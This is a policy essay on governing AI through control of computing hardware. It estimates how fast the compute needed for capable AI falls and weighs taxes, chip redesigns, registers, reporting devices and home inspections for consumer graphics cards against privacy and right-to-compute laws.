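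American banking law also offers a model for limiting disclosure. Under a separate procedure, investigators can ask financial institutions whether they hold accounts for people or organisations reasonably suspected, on credible evidence, of terrorism or money laundering. FinCEN handled 1,065 such requests concerning 6,883 subjects in fiscal year 2025, compared with 21.5 million cash reports. Cloud providers could likewise hold their own customer files and answer questions about named suspects. This would be less useful for finding unknown suspects, but a government could still require reports on the largest computing jobs.

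A judge could check the evidence before a company hands over a customer's file. Courts could also review shutdown orders and refusals of chip licences, although a business that depends on AI might fail while waiting for a ruling. Plan A suggests that courts could act as a "backstop" for regulators, which Krier mocks as a reinvention of judicial review. These protections depend on the quality of a country's courts, and negotiators of a treaty that covers both the United States and China cannot assume that citizens of both could successfully challenge their government.

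An expiry date can limit a rule more than a duty to review it does. A law that took effect in January 2021 required the Treasury to review the cash threshold and report within a year, yet the threshold was still $10,000 when GAO published its audit in December 2024. With an expiry date, the old rule would have lapsed unless someone acted to keep it. But an expiry date achieves little if renewal is automatic in practice, as the history of American secrecy orders on inventions suggests, so renewal should preferably require a vote in the legislature rather than an agency's signature.

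Governments could also postpone the strictest controls. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests agreeing in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. Having a chip register would then not be enough to justify tighter control. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, because people have often ignored warning signs they once called obvious.

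Split control reduces leverage only if several parties must agree before anyone can act. Under Plan A, either the United States or China could halt the chips without the other's agreement, so citizens would have a second government to worry about. Buterin still sees an advantage in the plan's version, because a shutdown would also hit the side that triggered it, making it poorly suited to targeting selected opponents. But a government could refuse a chip buyer's licence to a company it disliked with almost no harm to itself, and the company would need a court to overturn the decision.

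## How much hardware general AI needs, and how fast the need falls

Chip rules can leave most people alone only while the most capable AI needs hardware that few people own. Every year, better methods and cheaper chips bring the cost of a given AI system closer to what ordinary people can afford. Engineers are also learning to spread one training run over many sites, so the chips for a large run might never be in one place where an inspector could find them.

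### Better methods and cheaper chips

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard estimate of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. Based on more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, it estimates that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months, so efficiency roughly tripled each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to yearly gains of 5.3 to 1.8 times.

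Newer estimates are mostly higher. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a researcher estimated how fast the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls. The researcher fitted trend lines to the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached each level with the least compute so far. The median trend is a 16-fold fall per year, while an average using weights the researcher chose by judgement is about 60-fold. The researcher forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

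This is "catch-up" progress, the speed at which later developers can reproduce what someone has already done. It is the right measure for estimating when a home computer could match today's data centres. But one commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* called the rate an overestimate, partly because developers of newer models are more likely to have tuned them to do well on the tests.

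Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter piece that gives its author's personal view, collects estimates of how fast the computing needed for a given AI capability falls. They range from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300 a year. They vary so much because companies often keep their training compute secret and because tests become too easy within a few years. The author's best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, but the author warns that this guess might change from one day to the next. The evidence supports little more precision than saying that the need falls severalfold each year.

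Much of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. In distillation, for example, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. But someone with a lot of compute has to train the larger model first, so distillation helps small developers follow the large ones but not get ahead of them.

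Chips improve more slowly than methods. If the price of computing falls 30% a year, the figure Scott Alexander gives, a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing each year, or ten times as much after six and a half years. The gains multiply, so if methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.4-fold, the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of about 4.3 a year.

### Training over the internet

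In ordinary training, thousands of chips work on the same model and share their results after every step. Fast cables inside a data centre make this possible. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way over such connections would take 5,000 years.

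Engineers have found two main ways to reduce the traffic. Each site can train its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing anything. In one experiment, sites went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Sites can also compress what they send by passing on only the largest changes and rounding them heavily. Both methods lose some information, and the loss grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. A simple extrapolation suggests that a run over 10,000 sites would need six times the compute of a centralised one.

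In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report what they call the largest decentralised training run so far. They trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 5 × 10^23 operations by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes the result as a model that people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

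Anyone could join the run without approval, so oversight could not rely on a company to vouch for the participants. But each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, puts the cost at about $50 an hour and notes that almost nobody could take part. Import AI counts about 20 participants. A regulator with a register of AI chips could still have found the owners.

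Other groups claim bigger models. 0G Labs (2026) says in a press release that it trained one with 107 billion parameters in July 2025, and TAO Daily's *Bittensor Is About To Break Its Own AI Record Again* reports that a developer has started a run with 176 billion. But a model's parameter count is a poor guide to how much training it received. Cruz's own Orion-100B has 100 billion parameters but was trained on only 1.1 billion tokens before the company stopped the run to save money. That training took about 7 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/700 as many as Covenant-72B's.

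Home graphics cards have too little memory for Covenant's approach, in which every participant holds the whole model. Orion-100B instead divided the model so that each device stored only a few of its layers. Those devices were still 80-gigabyte chips in five American data centres, and Cruz lists consumer cards as future work. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes training runs that already combine graphics cards in people's homes with rented machines. One of them, in September 2026, trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 62.4 billion tokens, using about a hundredth of Covenant-72B's compute. Pluralis' live dashboard for another run showed the company itself supplying 92% of the computing power and the chips reaching 20.5% of their theoretical speed, compared with 40% in a data centre.

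The scale of decentralised training has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold a year for the largest ordinary runs. Epoch AI found that the largest ordinary runs were still about 1,000 times bigger at the end of 2025, and calculated that the gap would close in five and a half years if both trends held. It doubts they will, because organisers would struggle to gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project ever, simulated proteins on donated machines. At its peak speed it could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in a hundred days, roughly the size of GPT-4's training run and twice the EU's threshold. So a very successful volunteer network could match the scale of the early 2020s but would stay far behind the largest runs.

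### From a data centre to one graphics card

How long would it take before a single consumer card could do what now takes a data centre? Suppose the card performs 2 × 10^14 operations a second and runs at 40% of full speed for a year:

2 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10^21 operations

A run of 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly the scale of the largest known runs of 2025, is about 200,000 times as much. If methods improve by a factor *g* each year, the gap closes after ln(200,000) ÷ ln(*g*) years. The last column also includes a 1.43-fold yearly improvement in the card, as would happen if gaming cards followed the 30% price trend.

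| Yearly gain from better methods | Basis | Years to close the gap | Years if cards also improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 11 | 8.4 |
| 6 times | A middling rate, for illustration | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| 20 times | MIRI researcher's forecast | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| 60 times | MIRI researcher's high estimate | 3.0 | 2.7 |

Each estimate is more uncertain than the table suggests. The 80% interval in Epoch AI's newsletter piece is 2 to 50 times a year, which gives a range of about 3 to 18 years.

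People could also pool their cards. A thousand cards would shrink the gap to 200-fold, or to about 800-fold if each eightfold increase in the number of sites cuts efficiency by a factor of 1.5, as going from one site to eight did. If the hardware needed falls threefold a year, the 800-fold gap would close in about six years, compared with 11 years for a single card.

Memory is the main thing missing from this arithmetic. Storing 72 billion parameters at two bytes each takes 144 gigabytes, six times the memory of an RTX 4090, and training has to store several more numbers for each parameter. A machine can move data in and out of slower storage, but then the chip is idle much of the time. Better methods may also produce models small enough to fit, but the need for memory may not fall as fast as the need for operations.

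The table gives the time until a card could match the training of a leading model from 2025, which is not the same as general AI. If general AI first took a hundred times more compute, the wait would be about four years longer if the compute needed fell threefold a year, and about one year longer if it fell sixtyfold. Developers also run many experiments before the final training run, so a hobbyist with only enough compute for one attempt would need a very reliable recipe.

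### Do the rates hold for small runs?

Most of the measured gains come from models that companies trained in large runs, and they may not carry over to a single card. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern language models with LSTMs, the design that came before the Transformer, at several sizes of training run. For small models, at the performance a Transformer reaches with 10^15 operations, all the improvements together cut the computation needed by a factor of only about 8. At 10^16 operations the factor could be about 20, which is still less than chips improved over the same period. But the factor grows with the size of the run, and extending the trend to 10^23 operations puts it above 20,000.

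Epoch AI converts the figure at 10^23 into a gain of 2.23 times a year, which implies a period of about twelve years. A total gain of 20 times over the same period is only about 1.3 times a year. One year of work by a graphics card lies between the two sizes, and interpolating on a logarithmic scale gives a gain of about 2 times a year. At that rate, the 200,000-fold gap would close in around 18 years.

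This calculation is rough and rests on limited evidence. The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so every figure for 10^23 is extrapolated across five powers of ten. They also left out most of the improvement in data and in what developers do after the main training run, where small models may have gained a lot. Still, the experiments are a good reason to distrust the shortest waits in the table.

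Past progress may favour large runs only because the companies paying for the research had large computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers under a long-term shortage of compute might develop methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. This complicates chip control, because a government that kept chips scarce for long enough would give researchers a stronger reason to find methods that need fewer of them.

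### Byrnes's case for a sudden drop

All of these estimates assume that AI will keep improving along its present path. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a different path in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He argues that language models will never become superintelligent and that someone will eventually build brain-like AGI instead, which would need "frighteningly little" compute.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he thinks it is more or less one general learning algorithm that starts out knowing almost nothing. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the fairly small human genome. Evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people, yet people with this same brain design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which anyone needed on the African savannah. So a compact algorithm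 that can learn almost anything must exist, though nobody has worked out what it is.

To get from there to a number, Byrnes estimates how much computing a brain does. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) he starts from a report by Joe Carlsmith:

1. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. Byrnes thinks the upper end is too cautious and uses 10^13 to 10^14.
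2. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 operations for each signal. Byrnes thinks 1 is enough.
3. Byrnes would then cut the result by a further factor of perhaps 100, because a program that does the same job as the brain need not imitate every cell. He says openly that he gives no justification for the size of this cut.

He concludes that 10^14 operations a second should be more than enough to run a human-level AI. As an analogy for the third step, he cites a programmer who needed a 3-gigahertz computer to imitate a 3-megahertz games console perfectly, although much slower computers had run the same games for years using imperfect imitations.

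He estimates that an adult brain holds at most about 100 billion bits (12.5 gigabytes) of learned information, about half of what an RTX 4090 can store. He gives a 75% chance that one such card could run a human-level AI.

Byrnes's result depends heavily on his choices. Carlsmith's ranges multiply to give 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, and the top of that range would take 500 cards working at full speed. In early 2023, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17, though Byrnes suspects the forecasters were assuming no major new algorithms.

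### Checking the training estimate

Running a model is the easier half of the problem. Byrnes also claims that one gaming card or so could train a human-level AI from scratch, with 1,000 times less compute than developers were using for language models in 2022. If he has a model like GPT-4 in mind, this can be checked. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22:

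2 × 10^22 ÷ 2.5 × 10^21 operations per card-year ≈ 8 card-years

Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that training runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. Eight years is far longer than that, so "one gaming card" looks optimistic, unless Byrnes means a smaller model from 2022. If that model used a tenth of GPT-4's training compute, one card could do a thousandth of its training run in less than ten months.

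Ten H100 chips running at 40% of full speed would finish 2 × 10^22 operations in about two months. At $2 per chip-hour, renting them would cost about $28,000. MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 such chips outside a monitored facility. Even if Byrnes's estimate were ten times too low, a small company could afford the run.

A bigger doubt concerns how Byrnes estimates the compute needed to train general AI from the compute needed to run it. By his own account, the ratio of training compute to running compute is about ten million times lower if he estimates it from brains than if he extrapolates from language models, and he has no good explanation for the difference. A brain may learn from so little because evolution did part of the learning in advance, in which case programmers would have to supply that part. Byrnes rejects this and thinks a small team could find the necessary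 settings by trial and error.

He expects that once the method is known, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence. If the hardware cost $28,000, far more people than that could afford it, so his number makes more sense as a guess at how many would have the skill. He also thinks that very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, would separate the first impressive results from superintelligence. If he is right, knowing where all the giant data centres are would help only a little.

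### How likely is such a jump?

Plan A argues that large advances using far less compute than frontier systems are rare. People have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success, which suggests that the problem is hard.

Byrnes concedes that it is unusual for a very profitable technology to have been possible years before it was invented. He cites exceptions such as wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably the nuclear chain reaction, and points out that nobody has solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem, despite a million-dollar prize. A solution can be simple in hindsight and still take decades to find. This fairly answers the claim that no such algorithm can exist, but it gives no reason to expect the discovery soon. Byrnes guesses 5 to 25 years and is not confident in the range.

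The history of language models partly supports each side. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the efficiency gain (measured on a logarithmic scale) at 2023 levels of compute to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Progress has therefore come largely from rare, large jumps between designs, much as Byrnes expects. But that switch improved efficiency mainly in large training runs, and his argument depends on a jump that improves it in small ones.

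Discovering better algorithms may also take a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago team's review of past advances. The team found that researchers could not develop the largest advances on small models and then scale them up, because showing that they worked took large amounts of compute. But Byrnes points out that people do far more experimenting on small computers than on large ones, so a university group or a startup could come across an algorithm that behaves very differently. The Chicago finding concerns advances within the present approach, and it may not apply to an algorithm that inherently needs little compute.

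Much of the disagreement comes from Byrnes's view that language models are not a continuous path to superintelligence. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think they are. He doesn't argue for his view in the essay, and he accepts that he could be wrong. But the risk to chip governance remains even if he is wrong. If a company reached general AI with a huge language model, someone could later discover a method that needs much less hardware, perhaps with that model's help.

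The brain shows that human-level learning is possible on about 20 watts, without a data centre, but not that anyone will find the algorithm this decade or that graphics cards would run it as efficiently as nerve cells do. A cautious government would treat a sudden drop in the hardware needed as a serious possibility and a gradual decline as very likely.

### A fixed capability and the frontier

Even if a single graphics card could one day train a model as good as today's best, the best model at that time would probably still come from a large data centre, because whoever has 100,000 chips can use the same improved methods as the card's owner.

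Epoch AI's newsletter piece defines effective compute as a developer's compute multiplied by its efficiency gains. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year and methods become three times as efficient, a leading company's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, compared with about 4.3-fold for someone who always buys the latest graphics card. The card's owner needs less compute each year to reach a fixed capability, but still falls further behind the leading company.

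That does not guarantee a growing lead in performance, because each doubling of compute may bring a smaller improvement than the last. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with small budgets could catch up with the frontier as hardware and methods improve for everyone. Leading companies can delay this by keeping their best methods secret, but in the model small developers still catch up in the long run if some progress is shared.

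Supporters of chip control can argue that only the most powerful AI matters, because it would belong to a few large organisations that officials can supervise and that could protect everyone else from whatever people train at home. Byrnes rejects this argument in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. Designing and releasing a deadly virus takes a certain level of ability, and an AI that reaches it remains just as dangerous unless the owners of more capable AI use it for defence. Those owners might fail to coordinate, find that attack is easier than defence, or never try. He gives the example of risky research on making viruses more dangerous, which powerful institutions full of clever people have not managed to stop.

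Whose hardware a chip rule must cover depends on what the government wants to prevent. To stop one company or country from gaining a decisive lead, it has to watch whoever has the most compute, and those organisations are likely to remain few and visible for as long as scale brings an advantage. If it is worried about a specific ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, it has to track how fast the cost of training a model with that ability falls. Epoch AI points out that rapid progress could let novices train such a model shortly after the leading companies first build one. A chip rule aimed at that ability would have to cover more and smaller owners of hardware every year, even if the largest data centres stayed well ahead.

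## Extending chip controls to home computers

If a home graphics card could train an AI that a government considers dangerous, controlling AI through chips would mean regulating computers that people also use to play games, edit holiday videos and store private letters. Sastry and colleagues warn that consumer and AI computing may become harder to separate, in which case governments might have to rely more on other tools. A government that continued to rely on chip controls could do anything from raising the price of a card to searching the owner's home.

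How much these measures could achieve depends on how many graphics cards a training run needs. If it needs thousands, a government only has to stop anyone from gathering that many. If one is enough, as Steven Byrnes thinks possible, everyone who owns a good graphics card already has the hardware.

### The four properties at home and at the factory

Officials can find a data centre by its size and power supply, but they could not easily identify AI training in a home by its electricity use. An RTX 4090 graphics card draws up to 450 watts, less than an electric heater, and it draws much the same power for a demanding game as for training AI. Running the card day and night would raise the electricity bill, but a higher bill could also come from heating a spare room.

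Sellers can withhold a graphics card only until someone buys it. A cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time, but nobody can remotely disable a card in someone's home unless the manufacturer built in a way to do so.

Officials can still look up a card's speed and ask the manufacturer how many were made, but this information is less useful for home computers than for data centres. Counting chips in data centres helps officials rule out organisations that own too few for the regulated work. If one card is enough for that work, the count can't rule out anyone who owns one.

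Of the features that make AI chips governable, concentrated supply would carry over best to home computers. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study from an AI policy think tank, says that a handful of American companies dominate the market for consumer graphics processors. Under Plan A, according to Astral Codex Ten, auditors in chip factories would check that new AI chips went to monitored data centres. They could also count consumer chips and examine their design, but those chips would then go to shops. A government could therefore decide how many cards manufacturers make and what the cards can do, but it could not control who used them or for what.

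### How many people own a capable card

Nobody keeps a register of graphics-card owners, so any count is a rough estimate. Valve, which runs the online games shop Steam, reported 132 million monthly users in 2021. In its voluntary hardware surveys, around 1% of computers have had an RTX 4090, which suggests about 1.3 million of these cards. The estimate leaves out newer cards, people who don't use Steam and cards that businesses bought for other work. However, the survey may attract people with unusually good machines, which would inflate it.

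A rule that also covered mid-range gaming cards would affect tens of millions of people, and one that covered phones would affect billions.

### Taxes and production caps

A tax or a cap on production would intrude least. Buyers would pay more, but they would not have to give their names or explain what they wanted the card for. Neither measure would affect cards already sold, except by raising their second-hand price.

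Plan A would restrict consumer hardware only if production grew substantially. As Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten, the plan estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world today, linked together. He thinks that even the Chinese government could not enlist so many in secret. The danger would grow if an AI-driven boom greatly increased the amount of consumer hardware. If production seemed likely to reach about twice today's level, governments could issue a limited number of tradable production permits, have consumer chips redesigned so that they could not train AI, or combine the two policies by requiring permits only for chips of the old design.

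Alexander says that nobody would lose a laptop or need a licence to buy one, and he describes the cost as a temporary tax. The size of that tax would depend on demand. Plan A separately caps industrial growth, and under that cap a permit adds about $200,000 to the cost of a robot in 2032. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, predicts an even higher price. Permits for home computers would surely cost far less, but under a strict cap during a boom, people with little money could still be unable to afford a good computer.

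The cap could also take effect sooner than Alexander suggests. He expects consumer computing to double in the mid-2030s even without a boom, which means growth of about 8% a year. That is plausible for the number of devices. But if consumer chips followed the 30% yearly fall in the price of computing power that he cites, and spending stayed the same, the computing power sold each year would double in about two years. So a cap on computing power would take effect much earlier than a cap on devices.

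The estimate of 5 to 10% covers everything from cheap phones to gaming computers, so it is a poor guide to high-end cards. Based on the earlier figures for a single card, about 200,000 cards running for a year could match a large 2025 training run if connecting them caused no loss of efficiency. With the loss that Epoch AI extrapolates for cards in separate homes, the number would be closer to 4 million. Both figures ignore the cards' limited memory. A stockpile in one place therefore seems a greater risk than a network of volunteers, though officials are also more likely to notice it.

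Better algorithms would weaken any cap. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, preventing production from doubling would offset only about eight months of algorithmic progress. Plan A would also slow that progress, and its cap on consumer hardware depends heavily on the slowdown. If a single card were enough, a cap would achieve almost nothing, because even a much smaller industry would put capable cards in many homes.

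### Can a card be good at games and bad at AI?

Selling cards that train AI poorly would allow people to buy as many as they liked. Today's consumer cards already differ from AI chips in several ways. Nvidia's specifications for two chips of the same period show where the gap is widest:

| | H100 (AI chip) | RTX 4090 (graphics card) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations a second | About 10^15 | About 1.7 × 10^14 |
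| Memory | 80 gigabytes | 24 gigabytes |
| Memory speed | 3,350 gigabytes a second | 1,000 gigabytes a second |
| Connection to other chips | 900 gigabytes a second | 64 gigabytes a second |
| Approximate price | $30,000–40,000 | $1,600 at launch |

If an H100 costs $40,000, the graphics card performs about four times as many operations per dollar. That agrees with IAPS's estimate of a three- to sixfold advantage for high-end consumer cards. The advantage shrinks in practice because large models need fast memory and connections. IAPS estimates that data-centre chips trained large models about three times as fast as consumer cards in 2025, and that the gap will grow to about five times by 2035.

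People have used gaming cards for AI despite these differences. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), some customers have bought them in large numbers and connected them for training, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service.

A wider gap is possible but hard to engineer, because graphics and AI both rely on multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. A graphics card rotates an object on the screen by multiplying the position of each corner by a four-by-four grid. A language model multiplies grids with thousands of rows and columns. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 grids takes about 69 billion multiplications, but the grids together contain only 34 million numbers, so the chip uses each number 4,096 times. If the chip can't store those numbers nearby, it wastes time fetching them again.

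In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) tested whether this difference could be used to slow AI selectively. They simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, and restricted the fast memory that its processing units share. With an eighth of the usual memory, the chip processed a user's prompt about 80% more slowly. When that memory took eight times as long to reach, the chip wrote its answer more slowly by a similar amount. Six other programs, including scientific and graphics work, generally slowed far less, though one scientific program also depended heavily on one type of fast memory. Switching off some of the processing units slowed nearly everything.

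These results are promising for a selective limit, but they concern running language models, not training them. Ma and Forzani designed the limits for emergencies, when an AI in a data centre might be misbehaving, and did not propose selling permanently restricted gaming cards. Newer games also use small neural networks to sharpen the picture, so slowing AI on gaming cards could make some games look worse.

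If the same limit worked on training, a job would take five times as long. Better methods cut the compute needed threefold a year, so they would cancel that delay in about a year and a half. The limit would probably also make the card slow at running a downloaded model, because training uses the same multiplications as running a model, plus about twice as many again to work out how to adjust the weights. Running a downloaded model is how people can use AI without a company seeing their questions.

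Slower connections between chips would affect home users much less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes data-centre chips with fast connections only inside small groups. The aim is to make a large training run take perhaps 100 times as long while leaving enough capacity to run most models. Someone with one gaming card would hardly notice this. But *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that research from Google DeepMind has cut the traffic needed for large-scale training about a hundredfold, which undermines this approach. Slower connections also would not hinder training on a single card.

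Chips with built-in networking limits do not exist yet, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds no analysis of which limit would stop frontier training but allow legitimate scientific computing. Designing the chips would take years, and replacing existing cards would take longer. Until then, millions of unrestricted cards would remain in use.

### The cryptocurrency precedent

Nvidia has already tried to restrict one use of its graphics cards. In February 2021, when miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards, it launched the RTX 3060 with a limiter meant to recognise Ethereum mining and halve its speed. The next month, Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit. It soon added limiters to newly made versions of several other cards, but cards already in people's homes kept their full speed. By May 2022, mining programs could run at full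 speed on most of the restricted cards. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, which removed the main reason for the limiter.

This is a discouraging precedent, because Ethereum mining was an easier target than AI training. It was one fixed calculation, while AI developers keep changing their methods. But the limiter relied partly on software, whereas nobody can restore fast memory that a manufacturer left out of a chip. Miners also earned money from every card they unlocked, and most gamers would have little reason to remove a limit on AI training.

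Nvidia has also limited the AI performance of some consumer cards for commercial reasons. Developers usually train models with a more precise kind of matrix multiplication, which the RTX 4090 runs at half the speed of a less precise kind. IAPS notes that manufacturers have an incentive to make consumer cards less useful for large AI jobs, because this encourages businesses to buy the expensive chips. A government could build on that incentive, but IAPS warns that the incentive might reverse if consumer cards became the only chips American companies could sell in China.

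The government would also have to define which cards are restricted. *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) describes how limits based on measured speed have caught flagship consumer products as well as data-centre chips. IAPS says that nobody has proposed a technical definition precise enough to stop manufacturers from designing around it. It recommends that, for now, the United States keep distinguishing chips designed or marketed for data centres from other chips. That distinction works for exports, but people could still train AI at home on cards marketed for other uses.

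### Registering buyers

A register of cards would require shops to check each buyer's identity and record the card's serial number, whereas a tax or a redesign would leave no record of who bought a card. People could no longer buy a powerful computer anonymously. To keep the register accurate, the law would also have to cover gifts and second-hand sales, as car registration does. The register could include cards already sold only if their owners came forward or shops handed over old sales records.

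A register of RTX 4090s alone would contain more than a million names, based on the estimate from Steam. If officials used it to look for suspicious owners and wrongly flagged 1%, they would investigate about 13,000 innocent people.

A register of large purchases would be much less intrusive. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that governments could probably exempt consumer cards if they limited the cards' usefulness for large-scale computing and stopped any one buyer from stockpiling them. A shop might have to report an order for 500 cards but not an order for one. According to the paper, intelligence agencies and data-centre inspectors would probably catch governments and major companies that used consumer cards on a large scale, but malicious actors could still obtain relatively small amounts of computing power.

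IAPS estimates that a well-funded Chinese effort could stockpile hundreds of thousands or even millions of consumer graphics cards over ten years. That would be enough computing power to reproduce GPT-4 quickly, but not enough to keep up with the most advanced models. Better policy and enforcement could reduce the number of cards by about two-thirds.

Neither kind of register would help much if one card could train a dangerous model. A list of large purchases would miss the person who trained it, and a full register would not distinguish that person from a million others who owned the same card.

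### Devices that report on their owners

To narrow down a list of a million people, officials would need to know what each card was doing. Cards could send them a yearly count of operations. Someone who plays games for three hours a day uses a card about an eighth of the time, while a long training run would use it day and night. If cards reported only when they had been in use for more than half the hours in a year, officials would receive no reports about most gamers.

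Reports of how much a home graphics card is used might also pick out an artist who renders animated films or a volunteer who lends a card to Folding@home for protein research. Officials would have to ask these people what they were doing or require the card to identify its programs. More frequent reports would be more intrusive, because hourly totals would show when someone was awake, at work or on holiday, while a yearly total reveals very little about a person's life.

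Owners would lose some control over their machines, as well as some privacy, if the machines had to report to the government. Manufacturers could build the reporting function into new cards. They would have to add it to older cards through a software update, which the law would have to require people to install. Nvidia's mining limiter suggests that some people would go to considerable trouble to avoid such software.

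### Inspecting homes

Inspectors could check every card, including those already sold, but owners would lose the privacy of their homes. A data-centre company can accept visits as a condition of its licence, and the inspectors see a workplace. In a home they would see the family's belongings, and from finding the card they would learn only that someone owned it. To learn whether it had been used to train an AI, they would have to search the computer's files. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for this, and a judge should not grant one merely because a person owns a gaming computer.

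Random inspections would also be very inefficient. Suppose a million people own capable cards and ten of them are training something dangerous. If inspectors visited 10,000 homes at random, they would have less than a 10% chance of finding even one of the ten:

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.096

Nearly everyone they searched would be innocent.

Officials could do better by following tips or other evidence against particular people. The searches would then be ordinary criminal investigations, which need neither a register nor reporting devices. But this approach would catch only people who had left a trace of their plans.

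### Right-to-compute laws

Some lawmakers want to restrict such measures before anyone introduces them. Montana's governor signed the state's Right to Compute Act on April 16, 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker*. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, which supports such laws, calls Montana the first jurisdiction in the world to enact one.

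The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) protects people's ability to own computing resources privately and use them for lawful purposes. A government restriction that infringes their rights to property and free expression must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest", and it must be the least restrictive way to achieve that interest. This test resembles strict scrutiny, the most demanding test American courts apply to laws affecting fundamental rights.

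The Act defines computing resources to include hardware, software and algorithms, so it could protect someone who writes AI code as well as someone who owns a graphics card. It also counts permits and administrative practices as restrictions if they limit the ordinary use of a computer. A state rule that slowed AI training on home computers would probably have to pass the test. A tax on graphics cards might not have to, since it would raise the price of a card without limiting what the owner could do with it.

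The protection has limits. The Act recognises compelling interests in preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and dealing with nuisances from data centres. This list is not exhaustive, so a court could add preventing a catastrophe. The protection also covers only lawful purposes, so Montana might be able to ban a type of AI training and then restrict the computers used for it, although a court could apply the same test to the ban.

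The Act also requires organisations that use AI to control critical infrastructure, such as power stations, to have a risk management policy. An earlier version of the bill would have required a way to shut the AI down.

The most important limit is that the Act binds only Montana's state and local governments. It does not override federal law, and a national register of graphics cards or a treaty like Plan A would be a federal matter.

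## Whether the advantage disappears or reverses when ordinary hardware suffices

If a researcher found a way to train dangerous AI on a single graphics card, a government that kept its chip rules but left home computers alone would intrude on hardly anyone, but it would also fail to prevent this kind of training. Chip control would then lose its advantage over research control, because being less intrusive is an advantage only if the rules still work.

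The government might make chip control work again by extending its rules to home computers, but it would have to watch millions of people. If it could get the same protection from research control while watching fewer people, chip control would be the more intrusive choice.

The advantage therefore reverses only if controlling research works. If neither approach can stop someone from training dangerous AI at home, neither has an advantage for that purpose. Chip control would still be the less intrusive way to supervise the largest training runs, which would need data centres as before.

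### Card owners outnumber researchers

The advantage could reverse because many more people own capable consumer hardware than have frontier AI expertise. Scher and colleagues think that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research, while more than a million probably own an RTX 4090 graphics card. The top AI companies have 5,000 technical staff, so there are about 260 card owners for each of them.

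The difference matters because every check makes mistakes. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent people or sites it checks:

| Group checked | Size | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 1,000 | 1 |
| Technical staff of top AI companies | 5,000 | 5 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 | 70 |
| Owners of an RTX 4090 | 1.3 million | 1,300 |
| Home machines | 100 million | 100,000 |

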